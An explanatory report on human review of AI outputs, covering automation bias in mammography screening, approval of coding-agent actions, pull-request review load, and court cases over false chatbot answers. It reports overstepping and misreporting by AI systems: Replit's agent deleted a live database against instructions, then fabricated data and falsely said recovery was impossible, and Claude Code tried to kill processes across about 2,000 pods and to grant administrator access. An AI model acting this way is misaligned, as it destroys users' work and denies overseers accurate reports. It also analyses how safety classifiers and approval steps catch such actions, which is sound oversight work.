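This pilot study had only 60 cases in its final analysis. Forty of them had cancer, compared with about six women in 1,000 in MASAI, and the researchers had included an unusually large number of AI errors. The drop in sensitivity is too large to ignore, but its exact size is uncertain.

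### How both results can hold

The experiments measured what happens when the software is wrong, while MASAI measured the effect on all the women, including the majority for whom the software was right. AI support can make radiologists worse at finding the cancers the software misses and still increase the total number they find.

In an invented group of 100 women with cancer, the software marks 90 of the cancers and misses 10. Radiologists working alone find 67 of the marked cancers and 7 of the unmarked ones, or 74 in total. With the software, they find 77 of the marked cancers but only 4 of the unmarked ones, or 81 in total. Three women miss an early diagnosis because of automation bias, but the programme finds seven more cancers overall.

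MASAI doesn't show that its radiologists were free of automation bias. Lång and colleagues thought there was no harmful bias because false alarms had not increased, but that is evidence only about whether readers accepted the software's false alarms. Readers can also overlook cancers that the software missed. The interval cancers are better evidence on that mistake, and they suggest that any such losses were no greater than the gains from using the software.

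The working conditions differed too. MASAI's radiologists looked at the image before they saw the AI's marks, and two of them read each of the riskiest cases. Most were very experienced. The researchers even hoped to make use of bias, expecting that knowing the score would make radiologists more alert with high-risk mammograms and less likely to raise false alarms with low-risk ones.

Other laboratory studies have found benefits when the software is mostly right. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI support and spent more of their time looking at the suspicious areas. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, argues that hospitals should therefore evaluate the radiologist and the software together. This seems right, since no one could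 have predicted the drop from 71% to 39% by testing either one alone.

The balance could also change over time. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists found more cancers later in the trial partly because they had come to trust the software. Lång and colleagues warn that good trial results may lead to over-reliance.

### The arithmetic of a checkpoint

A short formula shows how much a human checkpoint can achieve when people review only some of a system's outputs. Let p be the system's error rate, r the share of its errors that go to a reviewer, and c the reviewer's catch rate. Reviewers see a share r of the errors and catch a share c of those, so they remove r × c of all the errors:

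remaining error = p × (1 − r × c)

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong (p = 5%), and reviewers catch 60% of the errors they see. If they check 100 outputs chosen at random, they will see about 5 errors and catch about 3. That leaves about 47 errors, or 4.7% of all outputs.

Suppose instead that the system gives each output a risk score, and the 100 riskiest outputs contain 45 of the 50 errors. The reviewers catch 27 errors and leave 23, or 2.3% of all outputs. They catch nine times as many errors while reading the same number of outputs. MASAI used risk scores in the same way to assign its second readers.

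| Arrangement | r | c | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random review of 10% | 10% | 60% | 4.7% |
| Routing by risk | 90% | 60% | 2.3% |
| Review of everything | 100% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Routing by risk, better reviewers | 90% | 80% | 1.4% |
| Routing by risk, inattentive reviewers | 90% | 20% | 4.1% |
| Routing with a poor risk score | 50% | 60% | 3.5% |

Reviewing everything would take ten times as much work as routing and would only reduce the remaining error from 2.3% to 2.0%. It would probably do worse than that, because tired reviewers catch fewer errors. Once routing works well, an organisation gains more by improving its reviewers' catch rate than by sending them more cases.

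The formula treats r and c as separate, but the same error can lower both. When the software misses a cancer, it gives the mammogram a low score, so there is no second reader. The only radiologist who reads it is also less likely to find the cancer, because the low score reassures her. An organisation that measures its catch rate on risky cases will therefore overestimate how often reviewers catch the errors that the system made with high confidence.

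The formula also leaves out the harm reviewers do when they change a correct output. MASAI counted this harm as false alarms, and a business should count it too.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The catch rate depends largely on automation bias, and researchers have tried several ways to reduce it. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experimental studies with 19,774 participants. Eleven were in healthcare, and others covered fields such as finance, recruitment and national security.

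The best-supported remedy is to have people make their own decision before they see the AI's. The review describes an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people followed wrong recommendations less often under measures like this than when they were given explanations. Agudo and colleagues found that people who saw the AI's suggestion first were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong.

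Having doctors decide before they see the AI's answer doesn't always help. Cabitza and colleagues compared the two orders in medical diagnosis. Doctors who saw the AI's answer first were more accurate overall, though a wrong answer misled them more. Those who decided first sometimes kept their own wrong answers, or trusted the AI too much later because its earlier answers had matched theirs. If the AI is usually better than the person, showing its answer first may therefore produce fewer errors in total but leave more of the AI's errors uncorrected.

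People also dislike deciding first because it takes more effort, and deciding first works less well under time pressure. Cao and colleagues found that people given less time for the final decision relied more on the AI, while those given longer to study the case beforehand relied more on their own judgement. A company that asks staff to judge first but gives them ten seconds per case will probably benefit little from it.

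Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, went further than MASAI in keeping the readers independent. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's output, and the AI served as a third reader. An AI score above a set limit sent the case to a consensus meeting, even if neither radiologist had selected it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the three readers did better than standard double reading. This design prevents the AI from influencing the radiologists' first reading, but it doesn't save them time.

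Researchers still don't know the best moment to show the AI's output. Gommers told AuntMinnie that her team was comparing output shown as soon as the radiologist opens the images with output shown only on request (*AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*).

### Explanations and training

Explanations of the AI's output have been disappointing. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues gave radiologists heatmaps, which colour the areas of the image that most influenced the AI. Romeo and Conti report that the heatmaps improved accuracy only when the AI was right, and tended to encourage over-diagnosis when it was wrong. In other studies they reviewed, complex explanations overloaded people, very simple ones made over-reliance worse, and offering several kinds did not help people spot wrong recommendations.

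According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can reduce over-reliance on AI when they make checking its answer much easier than doing the task from scratch. For example, an insurance clerk can quickly check a quoted clause against the policy. A heatmap doesn't make checking much easier for a radiologist, because she still has to judge the highlighted area herself. It also can't mark a cancer that the software missed.

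Correcting the AI should also be easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

Training in the subject seems to help reviewers more than general knowledge about AI. In a study of 210 nurses and doctors who assessed wounds with AI support, Kücking and colleagues found that those trained in wound care were less likely to agree with false recommendations. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a moderate knowledge of AI relied on it too much, and more than people who knew very little or a lot. A one-hour introduction to AI could therefore make staff more confident without making them better reviewers.

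People's first impressions of the system also matter. Nourani and colleagues found that users who saw its strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underrated it. The radiologists in Dratsch's study began with ten correct suggestions, which may have made the later wrong ones more convincing. Many companies train staff with demonstrations that work perfectly, and they would do better to include some failures.

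In Kupfer and colleagues' study of recruitment, telling people that the AI could make mistakes led them to check more carefully, but stressing their responsibility for the decision had no significant effect. This is a problem for organisations that rely on making reviewers accountable. Dratsch had suggested accountability as a remedy, according to RSNA, the radiology society that published his experiment. One study of recruitment can't rule out that accountability works for doctors, whose mistakes may harm their careers.

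### Random audits of the cases rated safe

Routing leaves most outputs unreviewed, so an organisation also needs to check a random sample of those the system rated safe. The case for these audits is based more on arithmetic than on experiments.

In the earlier example, 900 of the 1,000 outputs go out without review, and 5 of them are wrong. Auditing 90 of the 900 would catch 0.3 errors on average, so audits do very little to reduce errors directly. Their purpose is to check whether the routing still works. At the same rates, an audit of 300 unreviewed outputs would find about one error. If the risk score got worse and captured only half the errors, the same audit would find about five, and the organisation would know something had changed.

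The auditors should not see the risk score. They will miss some errors too. If they catch 60% of errors, finding none in 300 outputs puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 1.7%, instead of the 1% it would be if they caught every error.

Audits are impractical when errors are very rare. In MASAI's group with scores of 1 to 7, radiologists found 6 cancers among 30,464 women, so rereading a thousand of those mammograms would often find no cancer. Following the women for two years was far more informative.

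Pesapane recommends that radiologists also write a line whenever they overrule the AI or it changes their mind. After a year, these notes would show where the software tends to fail in their department. They complement a random audit but can't replace it, because they leave out errors that neither the radiologists nor the software noticed.

### What most businesses lack

Screening results can be checked against evidence that doesn't depend on the original reviewers. If a woman develops breast cancer, doctors will usually diagnose it, and Sweden records the diagnosis in a cancer registry that researchers can match to her mammogram. Most businesses, however, never find out about many of their errors. A supplier will complain if an AI system underpays an invoice but may say nothing if it overpays. A customer who gets wrong advice may go elsewhere without complaining.

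MASAI also had unusually well-practised reviewers. Of its 16 radiologists, 11 read more than 5,000 screening examinations a year, and 14 had more than five years' experience reading them. Tests on the recalled women also showed them whether their suspicions were right. An employee who approves AI-written letters between other tasks has had much less practice and may never hear how the letters turned out.

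The trial also used the same standard views of each breast, the same make of machine and one version of Transpara throughout. A company's chatbot, by contrast, regularly receives new kinds of question, and its supplier may change the model. Lång and colleagues plan to keep the trial's mammograms so that researchers can test updated versions of the software against the known outcomes. A business could do the same with old cases whose correct answers it has confirmed, though its archive would go out of date faster than a collection of mammograms.

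Many businesses could copy the random assignment. An insurer could randomly send half of a group of claims through its existing review and the rest through review based on risk scores, then have independent experts judge a random sample from each. Without the experts' judgments, the insurer would learn which method was cheaper but not which made fewer mistakes.

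## Coding agents and approval before irreversible actions

A coding agent, which is an AI agent that writes and runs software, can change a live system before anyone has reviewed the change. Many companies therefore make it ask permission first. These requests are a form of human review, but a developer may face hundreds of them a day, and a few of the requested actions can't be undone.

### The database that Replit's agent deleted

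Replit is an online platform where people build software by telling an AI agent what they want. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneur community SaaStr, was using it to build a web app for a database of business contacts. He kept both the app and the database on Replit, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a university blog.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. Tom's Hardware reports that on the ninth day of the project he found that the agent had deleted the live database. He had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). SFist (2025) reports that the agent also had instructions to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

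These rules existed only as text for the agent to read. The agent evidently had technical permission to delete live data, because nothing stopped the deletion.

The agent then fabricated reports and user data, and wrongly stated that recovery was impossible. The Stack, a technology news site, points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that returned an app and its database to an earlier state. Vanlightly, who writes a technology blog, reports that Lemkin ran the rollback against the agent's advice and got his data back, but the university blog credits Replit with the recovery.

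In its messages, the agent also described a "catastrophic failure", a phrase in the headline of Nolan's *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* (2025), and said it had "panicked". A language model generates such explanations the same way it generates any other text, so they are poor evidence of why the deletion happened.

Replit's chief executive apologised. The company then introduced database separation and a safer rollback, according to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*. Separation usually means that the agent works on a development copy and can't reach the live data.

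### A near miss at Anthropic

Anthropic uses its own coding agent, Claude Code, and has published some of the agent's mistakes. The most serious one described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) happened during a long session on the company's computing cluster. Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have shut down AI training jobs running on hundreds of chips (GPUs). An automated check called auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

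Anthropic tells this story in a post promoting auto mode, and doesn't explain what the employee had asked for or how much work the company would have lost. Its earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, describes a mistake that nothing stopped. An employee asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code), and the agent deleted branches from the shared server. The employee may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

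### Approval, restricted access and backups

An approval step, restricted access and a backup would each have helped in a different way.

| Control | Replit's live database | Anthropic's training jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Approval enforced by software | The deletion would have waited for Lemkin's answer, and he would have had to notice the danger | The commands would have waited for an employee's answer, as they did for the automated check |
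| Restricted access | An agent limited to a development copy could not have deleted live data | An agent limited to jobs it had started could not have stopped anyone else's |
| Backups | Lemkin would lose only the changes made since the last backup | Jobs could restart from their last saved point, but the computing time since then would be lost |

Lemkin's instruction to show all changes first was an approval rule, but the software didn't enforce it. A real approval step is built into the software that carries out the agent's commands, so the agent can't skip it. According to a company press release carried by CIO Dive (2026), Singapore's framework for AI agents makes the same distinction, warning that safeguards in prompts "may be bypassed or 'forgotten'".

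Restricted access is the strongest of the three controls because it works even when nobody is paying attention. The first version of Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026) recommends giving an agent only the tools and data it needs for its task. It also suggests that users shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. That limit would not have helped Lemkin, because he presumably had the authority to delete his own database, so his agent needed fewer permissions than he had.

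Some agents need to change live data, and then the organisation has to rely more on approvals and backups. A backup is useful only if people know that it exists and works. Lemkin seems to have believed at first that his data was gone, although the documentation already covered rollback. A backup also wouldn't help with a leak, because restoring a database doesn't take back a copy that someone else has received.

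### Which actions need approval

An organisation can sort actions by how easily it can undo them, how many people or systems they reach, and what a mistake would cost. Lonkar's condition for when review is worthwhile also works for single actions. Let p be the chance that the proposed action is harmful, k the approver's catch rate, L the loss if the action goes ahead, and c the cost of interrupting someone to ask. Asking pays when

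p × k × L > c

Suppose that asking a developer to approve an action costs $1 of their time, that 1% of proposed actions are harmful, and that the developer catches half of those. If a bad file edit costs $20 to fix, asking saves 10 cents on average and isn't worth the interruption. If a wrongful deletion of customer records costs $100,000, asking saves $500 on average.

Even then, approval only halves the expected loss per proposed deletion, from $1,000 to $500. A tested backup that cut the cost of a wrongful deletion to $2,000 would reduce the expected loss to $20, even without approval.

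Here is one reasonable way to treat six ordinary actions:

| Action | Can the company undo it? | Reach and cost of a mistake | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a project file | There is nothing to undo | Low, unless the file holds passwords or personal data | Allow, and keep sensitive files out of the agent's reach |
| Edit a project file | Yes, in seconds, if the project keeps old versions | Low while the change stays in the agent's working copy | Allow, and review before the change joins the shared code |
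| Install a software package | Partly, since removing it doesn't reverse what it has already done | The machine and whatever the machine can reach | Allow from an approved list, otherwise ask |
| Release new code to customers | Usually, by returning to the old version | Every customer until then | Ask |
| Email all customers | No | Every recipient | Ask, showing the final text and the number of recipients |
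| Delete customer records | Only from a backup | The customers and every system that uses the records | Block by default, and have an authorised person do it after checking the backup |

The same command can belong in different rows, since it may delete a temporary file in one case and the company's accounts in another. The rules therefore have to be based on what a command will do as well as its name.

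IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database unrelated to its task. Users can add their own limits, such as on purchases above a certain amount. In May 2026 IMDA added more than ten case studies to its framework for agentic AI. Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes how three of the organisations place their controls.

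Dayos, a Singaporean company, built an agent that handles IT help desk requests. The agent resets passwords without asking, and Dayos audits those actions every two weeks. For moderately severe problems where the fix is only partly reversible, the agent proposes the fix and waits for a person to approve it. It can't act on the most severe requests, such as changing someone's access permissions. This restriction is sensible, because an approval step would make the outcome depend on whether a busy engineer was paying attention.

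Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, asks by default before editing files, running commands, making network requests or using external tools, although users can change these settings. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent edit files within the project without any check, since developers can see and reverse those edits later. Claude Code's approach seems better for routine coding, because unnecessary requests leave developers with less attention for dangerous ones.

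Before relying on approvals, GovTech, which develops digital services for Singapore's government, let only its own employees use coding agents, only for low-risk systems and without external tools. During this phase, it built central logging and tested the safeguards against attacks. It used what it learned to reduce the mental effort required of approvers.

### What the approver needs to see

A person can't judge a request without knowing the exact change, its effects and how to undo it. Suppose an agent wants to delete old accounts from a shop's database:

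| What the approver needs | A poor request | A useful request |
|---|---|---|
| The exact change | "Clean up old accounts?" | Delete 1,843 customers from the live database whose last login was before 1 January 2023 |
| The effects | "This will tidy the database" | Also deletes 5,210 orders, of which 12 are unpaid |
| The way to undo it | "This is safe" | Restore last night's backup, which takes 40 minutes and loses today's changes |

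An approver who saw the useful request would probably stop at the 12 unpaid orders. The poor one gives her no reason to hesitate.

Ordinary software should supply these facts where it can, by counting the affected records and checking the date of the last backup, because the agent may be wrong about them, as Replit's agent was about the rollback. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the classifier that decides whether to allow each action, so that a persuasive but mistaken explanation can't influence the decision. A human approver may find the agent's explanation helpful, but also needs the facts from another source.

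Technical names can also make it hard to see that an action has a large effect. In another of Anthropic's near misses, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the account. Someone who saw only the role's name could easily have approved the assignment. CodeBuddy explains complex commands in plain English, which should help, but the approver should also be able to see the command itself.

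IMDA advises keeping approval requests short and leaving out long logs. It also suggests letting people edit a complicated plan instead of making them accept or reject all of it.

Approval should cover only the change that the person saw. If they approved a change affecting 1,843 customers but it would affect 2,500 by the time the command runs, the software should stop and request approval again. Anthropic found that most of its classifier's misses occurred when it detected the danger but treated a vague instruction as consent. For example, "clean up the PR" doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the shared history of the code.

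### What a 97% acceptance rate means

Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, and by August 2026 it reported 97%. As with the disagreement rate in insurance reviews, neither figure shows whether the requests were reasonable or people approved them without reading them. If 10 of 1,000 requests were dangerous, two teams could each reject 30 requests, but one team could stop all 10 dangerous ones and the other only one.

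A company could tell the teams apart by comparing acceptance rates for routine and risky requests. Careful approvers will accept nearly every request to list files but far fewer to delete a database. The company could also measure whether people take longer over complicated commands, and how often someone later has to reverse an approved action. The most direct test is to plant dangerous requests, as an insurer can plant wrong denials.

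Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents and only 3% of its permission requests. Users therefore don't accept everything automatically. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another design, so the 39% rate doesn't show that they are good at spotting danger.

The acceptance rate also leaves out people who have turned approval requests off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. 62% of users have at some point either used that mode or set the tool to run shell commands without approval, and shell commands can do almost anything on a computer.

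Anthropic also tested this directly. Through a research vendor, it paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured.

Of 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the dangerous command. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

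The fall to 5% fits approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because they have already approved so many. But testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on, so fatigue can't explain most of the failures. The testers may not have understood the commands, or may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. Developers working on their own company's database would have more reason to be careful, so they may catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands.

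With a catch rate of 13.6%, approval would remove only $136 of the $1,000 expected loss in the deletion example.

Adding human review after the classifier would not have helped much either. The testers rejected only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Of the sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. Another limitation is that a model graded the harm.

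Anthropic makes the product and wanted to show that its new default was safe, so independent replication would be valuable. In a less favorable earlier test by Anthropic, the classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 8% to 30%. The classifier also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work.

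Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans in August 2026. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. This is good advice, but Anthropic's own experiment suggests that a yes-or-no prompt in the middle of a long session is a bad way to carry out that review.

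### Twice as many code changes to review

Developers also review an agent's finished work. On most software teams, a developer proposes changes to the shared code in a pull request, and a colleague reads them before they are merged.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this review at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

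| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Lines in a typical pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

Each active developer submitted 2.09 times as many pull requests as before. The company's total rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of human reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. These figures imply that people commented on roughly 1.7 times as many pull requests as before. But the number that no human reviewed grew about ninefold.

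The share of pull requests that developers merged stayed roughly flat, as did the share that reverted earlier changes. This is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it doesn't show that the reviews were as good as before or that the missing reviews were unnecessary.

If reviewers had become more lenient, one would expect a steady merge rate. A revert happens only when someone notices a problem and decides that undoing the change is the best fix. An undiscovered security flaw causes no revert, and developers often repair faults by writing more code. Bug fixes per developer did rise faster than pull requests as a whole, 2.6 times against 1.8 times at the April 2026 level of AI use, but He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the bugs were old or came from the new AI-written code.

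They also checked whether AI-written changes led to more repairs. Developers were no more likely to follow one with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next 7 or 14 days. That is reassuring about obvious faults, but the check would miss faults that take months to appear. If human reviewers had rarely caught the faults that lead to reverts, cutting back on human review would leave the revert rate unchanged. The company would learn more by planting known faults in a test copy of the code.

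The company gave its developers unlimited AI tools and set a public target, so other companies may see smaller changes. Data from public code projects shows a similar but less clear pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, a share that held steady from early 2024. The typical gap between these and AI-written pull requests was 8.1 percentage points, but it disappeared after the researchers adjusted for how much each contributor submitted.

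For people who operate fleets of agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, to below 30%. Their work was already reviewed less than other people's in early 2024. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. Pull requests from contributors who didn't own the code passed faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, although one would expect outsiders' changes to need more checking.

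### When proposals arrive faster than reviews

Suppose one reviewer spends five hours a day on pull requests and needs 15 minutes for each. She can review 20 a day. If developers and their agents submit 30 a day, the queue grows by 10 every day:

queue = (arrivals per day − reviews per day) × days

After 20 working days, 200 pull requests are waiting, and a new one will wait 10 working days for review. By then, other developers may have changed the surrounding code, so the reviewer may be judging a change written for an older version.

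The reviewer can keep up by spending 10 minutes on each review instead of 15, but she will probably catch fewer errors. Reviewers are especially tempted to rush permission requests, because the agent stops working until somebody answers. The company could hire a second reviewer, which would solve the problem until submissions exceeded 40 a day.

Matching the number of reviews to the number of submissions isn't quite enough, because work doesn't arrive evenly. If arrivals and review times vary at random, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average time from submission to decision:

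average time in days = 1 / (reviews per day − arrivals per day)

With 15 submissions a day and capacity for 20, the average time from submission to the end of review is a fifth of a day, or one hour of the reviewer's working time. With 19 submissions a day, it rises to a full day.

The company could get from 30 down to 15 by letting the safer half through after automated tests alone. Any errors the tests miss in that half will reach the live product, so the company has to be good at telling which changes are safe. In its updated framework, IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of everything agents do is impractical at scale, and recommends automated monitoring alongside human approval.

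He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read. The reviewer in the example could check three randomly chosen changes from the 15 approved automatically each day. That would raise her load to 18 changes a day and the average time to a decision from an hour to half a working day.

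## Telling users the limits at Air Canada, Aesthetify and Pieces Technologies

When no employee reads an AI system's answer before it goes out, only the customer can catch a mistake. Many companies therefore warn customers that the system may be wrong, as New York did on the MyCity chatbot's page. Air Canada and Aesthetify, a German beauty company, went to court over false answers from their chatbots. Both lost after arguing that customers could have found the truth elsewhere on the website.

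### Air Canada's bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, cheaper tickets for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who needed to travel immediately "or have already travelled" could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

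This was wrong. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page on the same website that ruled out claims after the trip. Moffatt paid full price for both flights and applied for the refund within a week. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out that it had also supplied the link. The airline offered a C$200 coupon, which Moffatt says they did not accept.

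One of Air Canada's three arguments to the tribunal was that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He considered the chatbot just a part of the website, and the airline responsible for all of it.

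The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the right answer on the bereavement page. Rivers replied that Air Canada had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Air Canada also relied on the terms of its tariff (its contract with passengers), but this defence failed too because the airline never gave the tribunal a copy.

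Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, which required showing that the airline owed a duty of care, that the chatbot's answer was untrue or misleading, that the airline had been negligent, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. He mentioned no testing in his reasons, and the airline told him nothing about what kind of chatbot it was. A dated test in which the chatbot answered questions about bereavement fares correctly would have been evidence of care, though it might not have won the case. Testing those questions would probably also have exposed the mistake, since the correct policy was one click away.

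Rivers awarded C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. (His figures contain two addition errors of C$10 each. From the prices he lists, the damages should have been C$670.88.)

The decision binds only Moffatt and Air Canada. Other tribunals and courts may find its reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to follow it. The tribunal that decided the case is an online body that resolves certain claims worth up to C$5,000, according to AHBL's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*.

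Rivers's decision doesn't discuss any warning, so he didn't have to decide whether a prominent one would have changed the result. Had Air Canada put a notice beside the chatbot telling customers to confirm fares on the policy page, it could have argued that relying on the chatbot alone was unreasonable. Moffatt could have replied that a company shouldn't publish an answer and leave the customer to find out whether it's true, and Rivers's reasoning leans towards that view.

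### Aesthetify's imaginary specialists

Aesthetify's managing directors are two doctors known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. They star in their own reality show, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Neither is a *Facharzt*, the German title for a doctor who has completed recognised specialist training and passed an exam.

On 3 April 2025 Aesthetify's chatbot answered three plain questions about the qualifications of the company's doctors. It described them as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, then in aesthetic medicine, then in aesthetic treatments. The last two specialist titles don't exist. Each answer ended with an offer to book an appointment.

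Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, demanded that Aesthetify sign a binding promise not to repeat the claims, and sued when the company refused. In the judgment, which the association has put online, the company says that a contractor trained the chatbot only on Aesthetify's own web pages and FAQs, stored in a database for the chatbot to search. Both sides agreed that these pages contained no false claim about the directors, so retrieval from accurate documents was not enough to prevent the error. The pages did advertise that other doctors at the company were specialists, so the model may have given the directors their colleagues' titles, but nobody established the cause.

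Aesthetify switched the chatbot off as soon as the association complained. Before switching it back on, the company instructed it to answer neutrally when a question contained *Facharzt* and added a filter that removed the word from its replies. These changes stop the false claims, but also stop the chatbot from telling a patient that one of the other doctors is a specialist.

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against Aesthetify on 12 May 2026. It rejected the company's argument that the chatbot worked autonomously and its answers therefore weren't the company's own commercial conduct. The court cited the quick repair as proof that Aesthetify had enough control over what the chatbot told customers. It compared the chatbot to a contract generator in an earlier case before Germany's Federal Court of Justice. That software produced documents without a human decision each time, but the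 company offering it was still responsible.

Aesthetify also argued that it couldn't have foreseen the answers. The court considered this irrelevant, because the company had broken the rule itself and was not being held responsible for someone else's act. It added that the argument would have failed anyway. It said people considering a cosmetic procedure will obviously ask whether the doctor is a specialist, so Aesthetify should have realised that the chatbot might hallucinate an answer, and should have made the easy fix before launch. The court left open whether the result would be different if a user provoked a false answer with a leading question.

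Aesthetify's last argument matters most for warnings. It claimed that the false answers couldn't mislead anyone commercially, because customers know that AI makes mistakes and would look at the doctors' profiles. The judges knew of no evidence that customers think this way. They believed that many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and that Aesthetify would hardly have installed the chatbot if its customers distrusted it. The court relied on its own knowledge of how consumers think rather than on a survey, but experiments on people's trust in language models mostly support the judges' view.

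The court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the three claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach. It also ordered the company to pay the association €260 for its warning letter. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the judgment as not final in June 2026, with an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice allowed. By early December 2026 there was no public report that Aesthetify had appealed.

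For now the order binds only Aesthetify and the association. Other German courts can disagree with the Hamm court, though they will probably read its reasoning closely. A ruling by the Federal Court of Justice would carry much more weight, because lower courts usually follow that court's decisions. DLA Piper sees the Canadian and German decisions as early signs that judges will treat chatbot statements like any other content on a company's website.

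Moffatt had to show that Air Canada was careless, so proof of careful testing could have helped the airline. The German association only wanted the false claims to stop and did not have to prove fault, so even an excellent test record would not have protected Aesthetify.

The German judgment doesn't discuss a warning on the website either. A company that puts "AI can make mistakes" in small print under the chat window would rely on much the same argument that failed for Aesthetify, that customers already know to check. A clear statement next to the answer that the chatbot can't confirm medical qualifications would be a stronger defence, because the test in German law is what an average consumer would understand. But it would be odd to publish that statement and still let the chatbot answer the question.

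### Knowing that it is AI and knowing where it fails

Both companies tried to separate themselves from what their software told customers. Since 1 January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred one version of that defence. A defendant sued over harm from an AI system it developed, modified or used can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

AB 316 doesn't make a company liable for every wrong answer, because the person suing still has to prove the rest of the case. The company can still dispute what caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or blame someone else for part of it. The law doesn't require companies to tell customers anything, but a prominent warning might still matter in a California court, for example as evidence that a customer acted unreasonably.

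Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to design their chatbots so that people learn, by their first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI system. The duty doesn't apply if this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. A company that has a chatbot built and runs it under its own name can count as the provider, so a clinic can't assume that its contractor carries the whole duty. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for small firms. The recent amendments to the Act gave makers of some existing tools more time to meet a separate Article 50 duty to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, but did not postpone the disclosure duty for chatbots.

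This notice would not have helped Moffatt, who knew that the chatbot wasn't an employee. Customers need to know that an answer comes from software, especially if they are lonely or in distress and might otherwise think that a person is listening. But to judge whether a refund deadline is right, they also need to know how often the chatbot gets deadlines wrong, and for which kinds of order.

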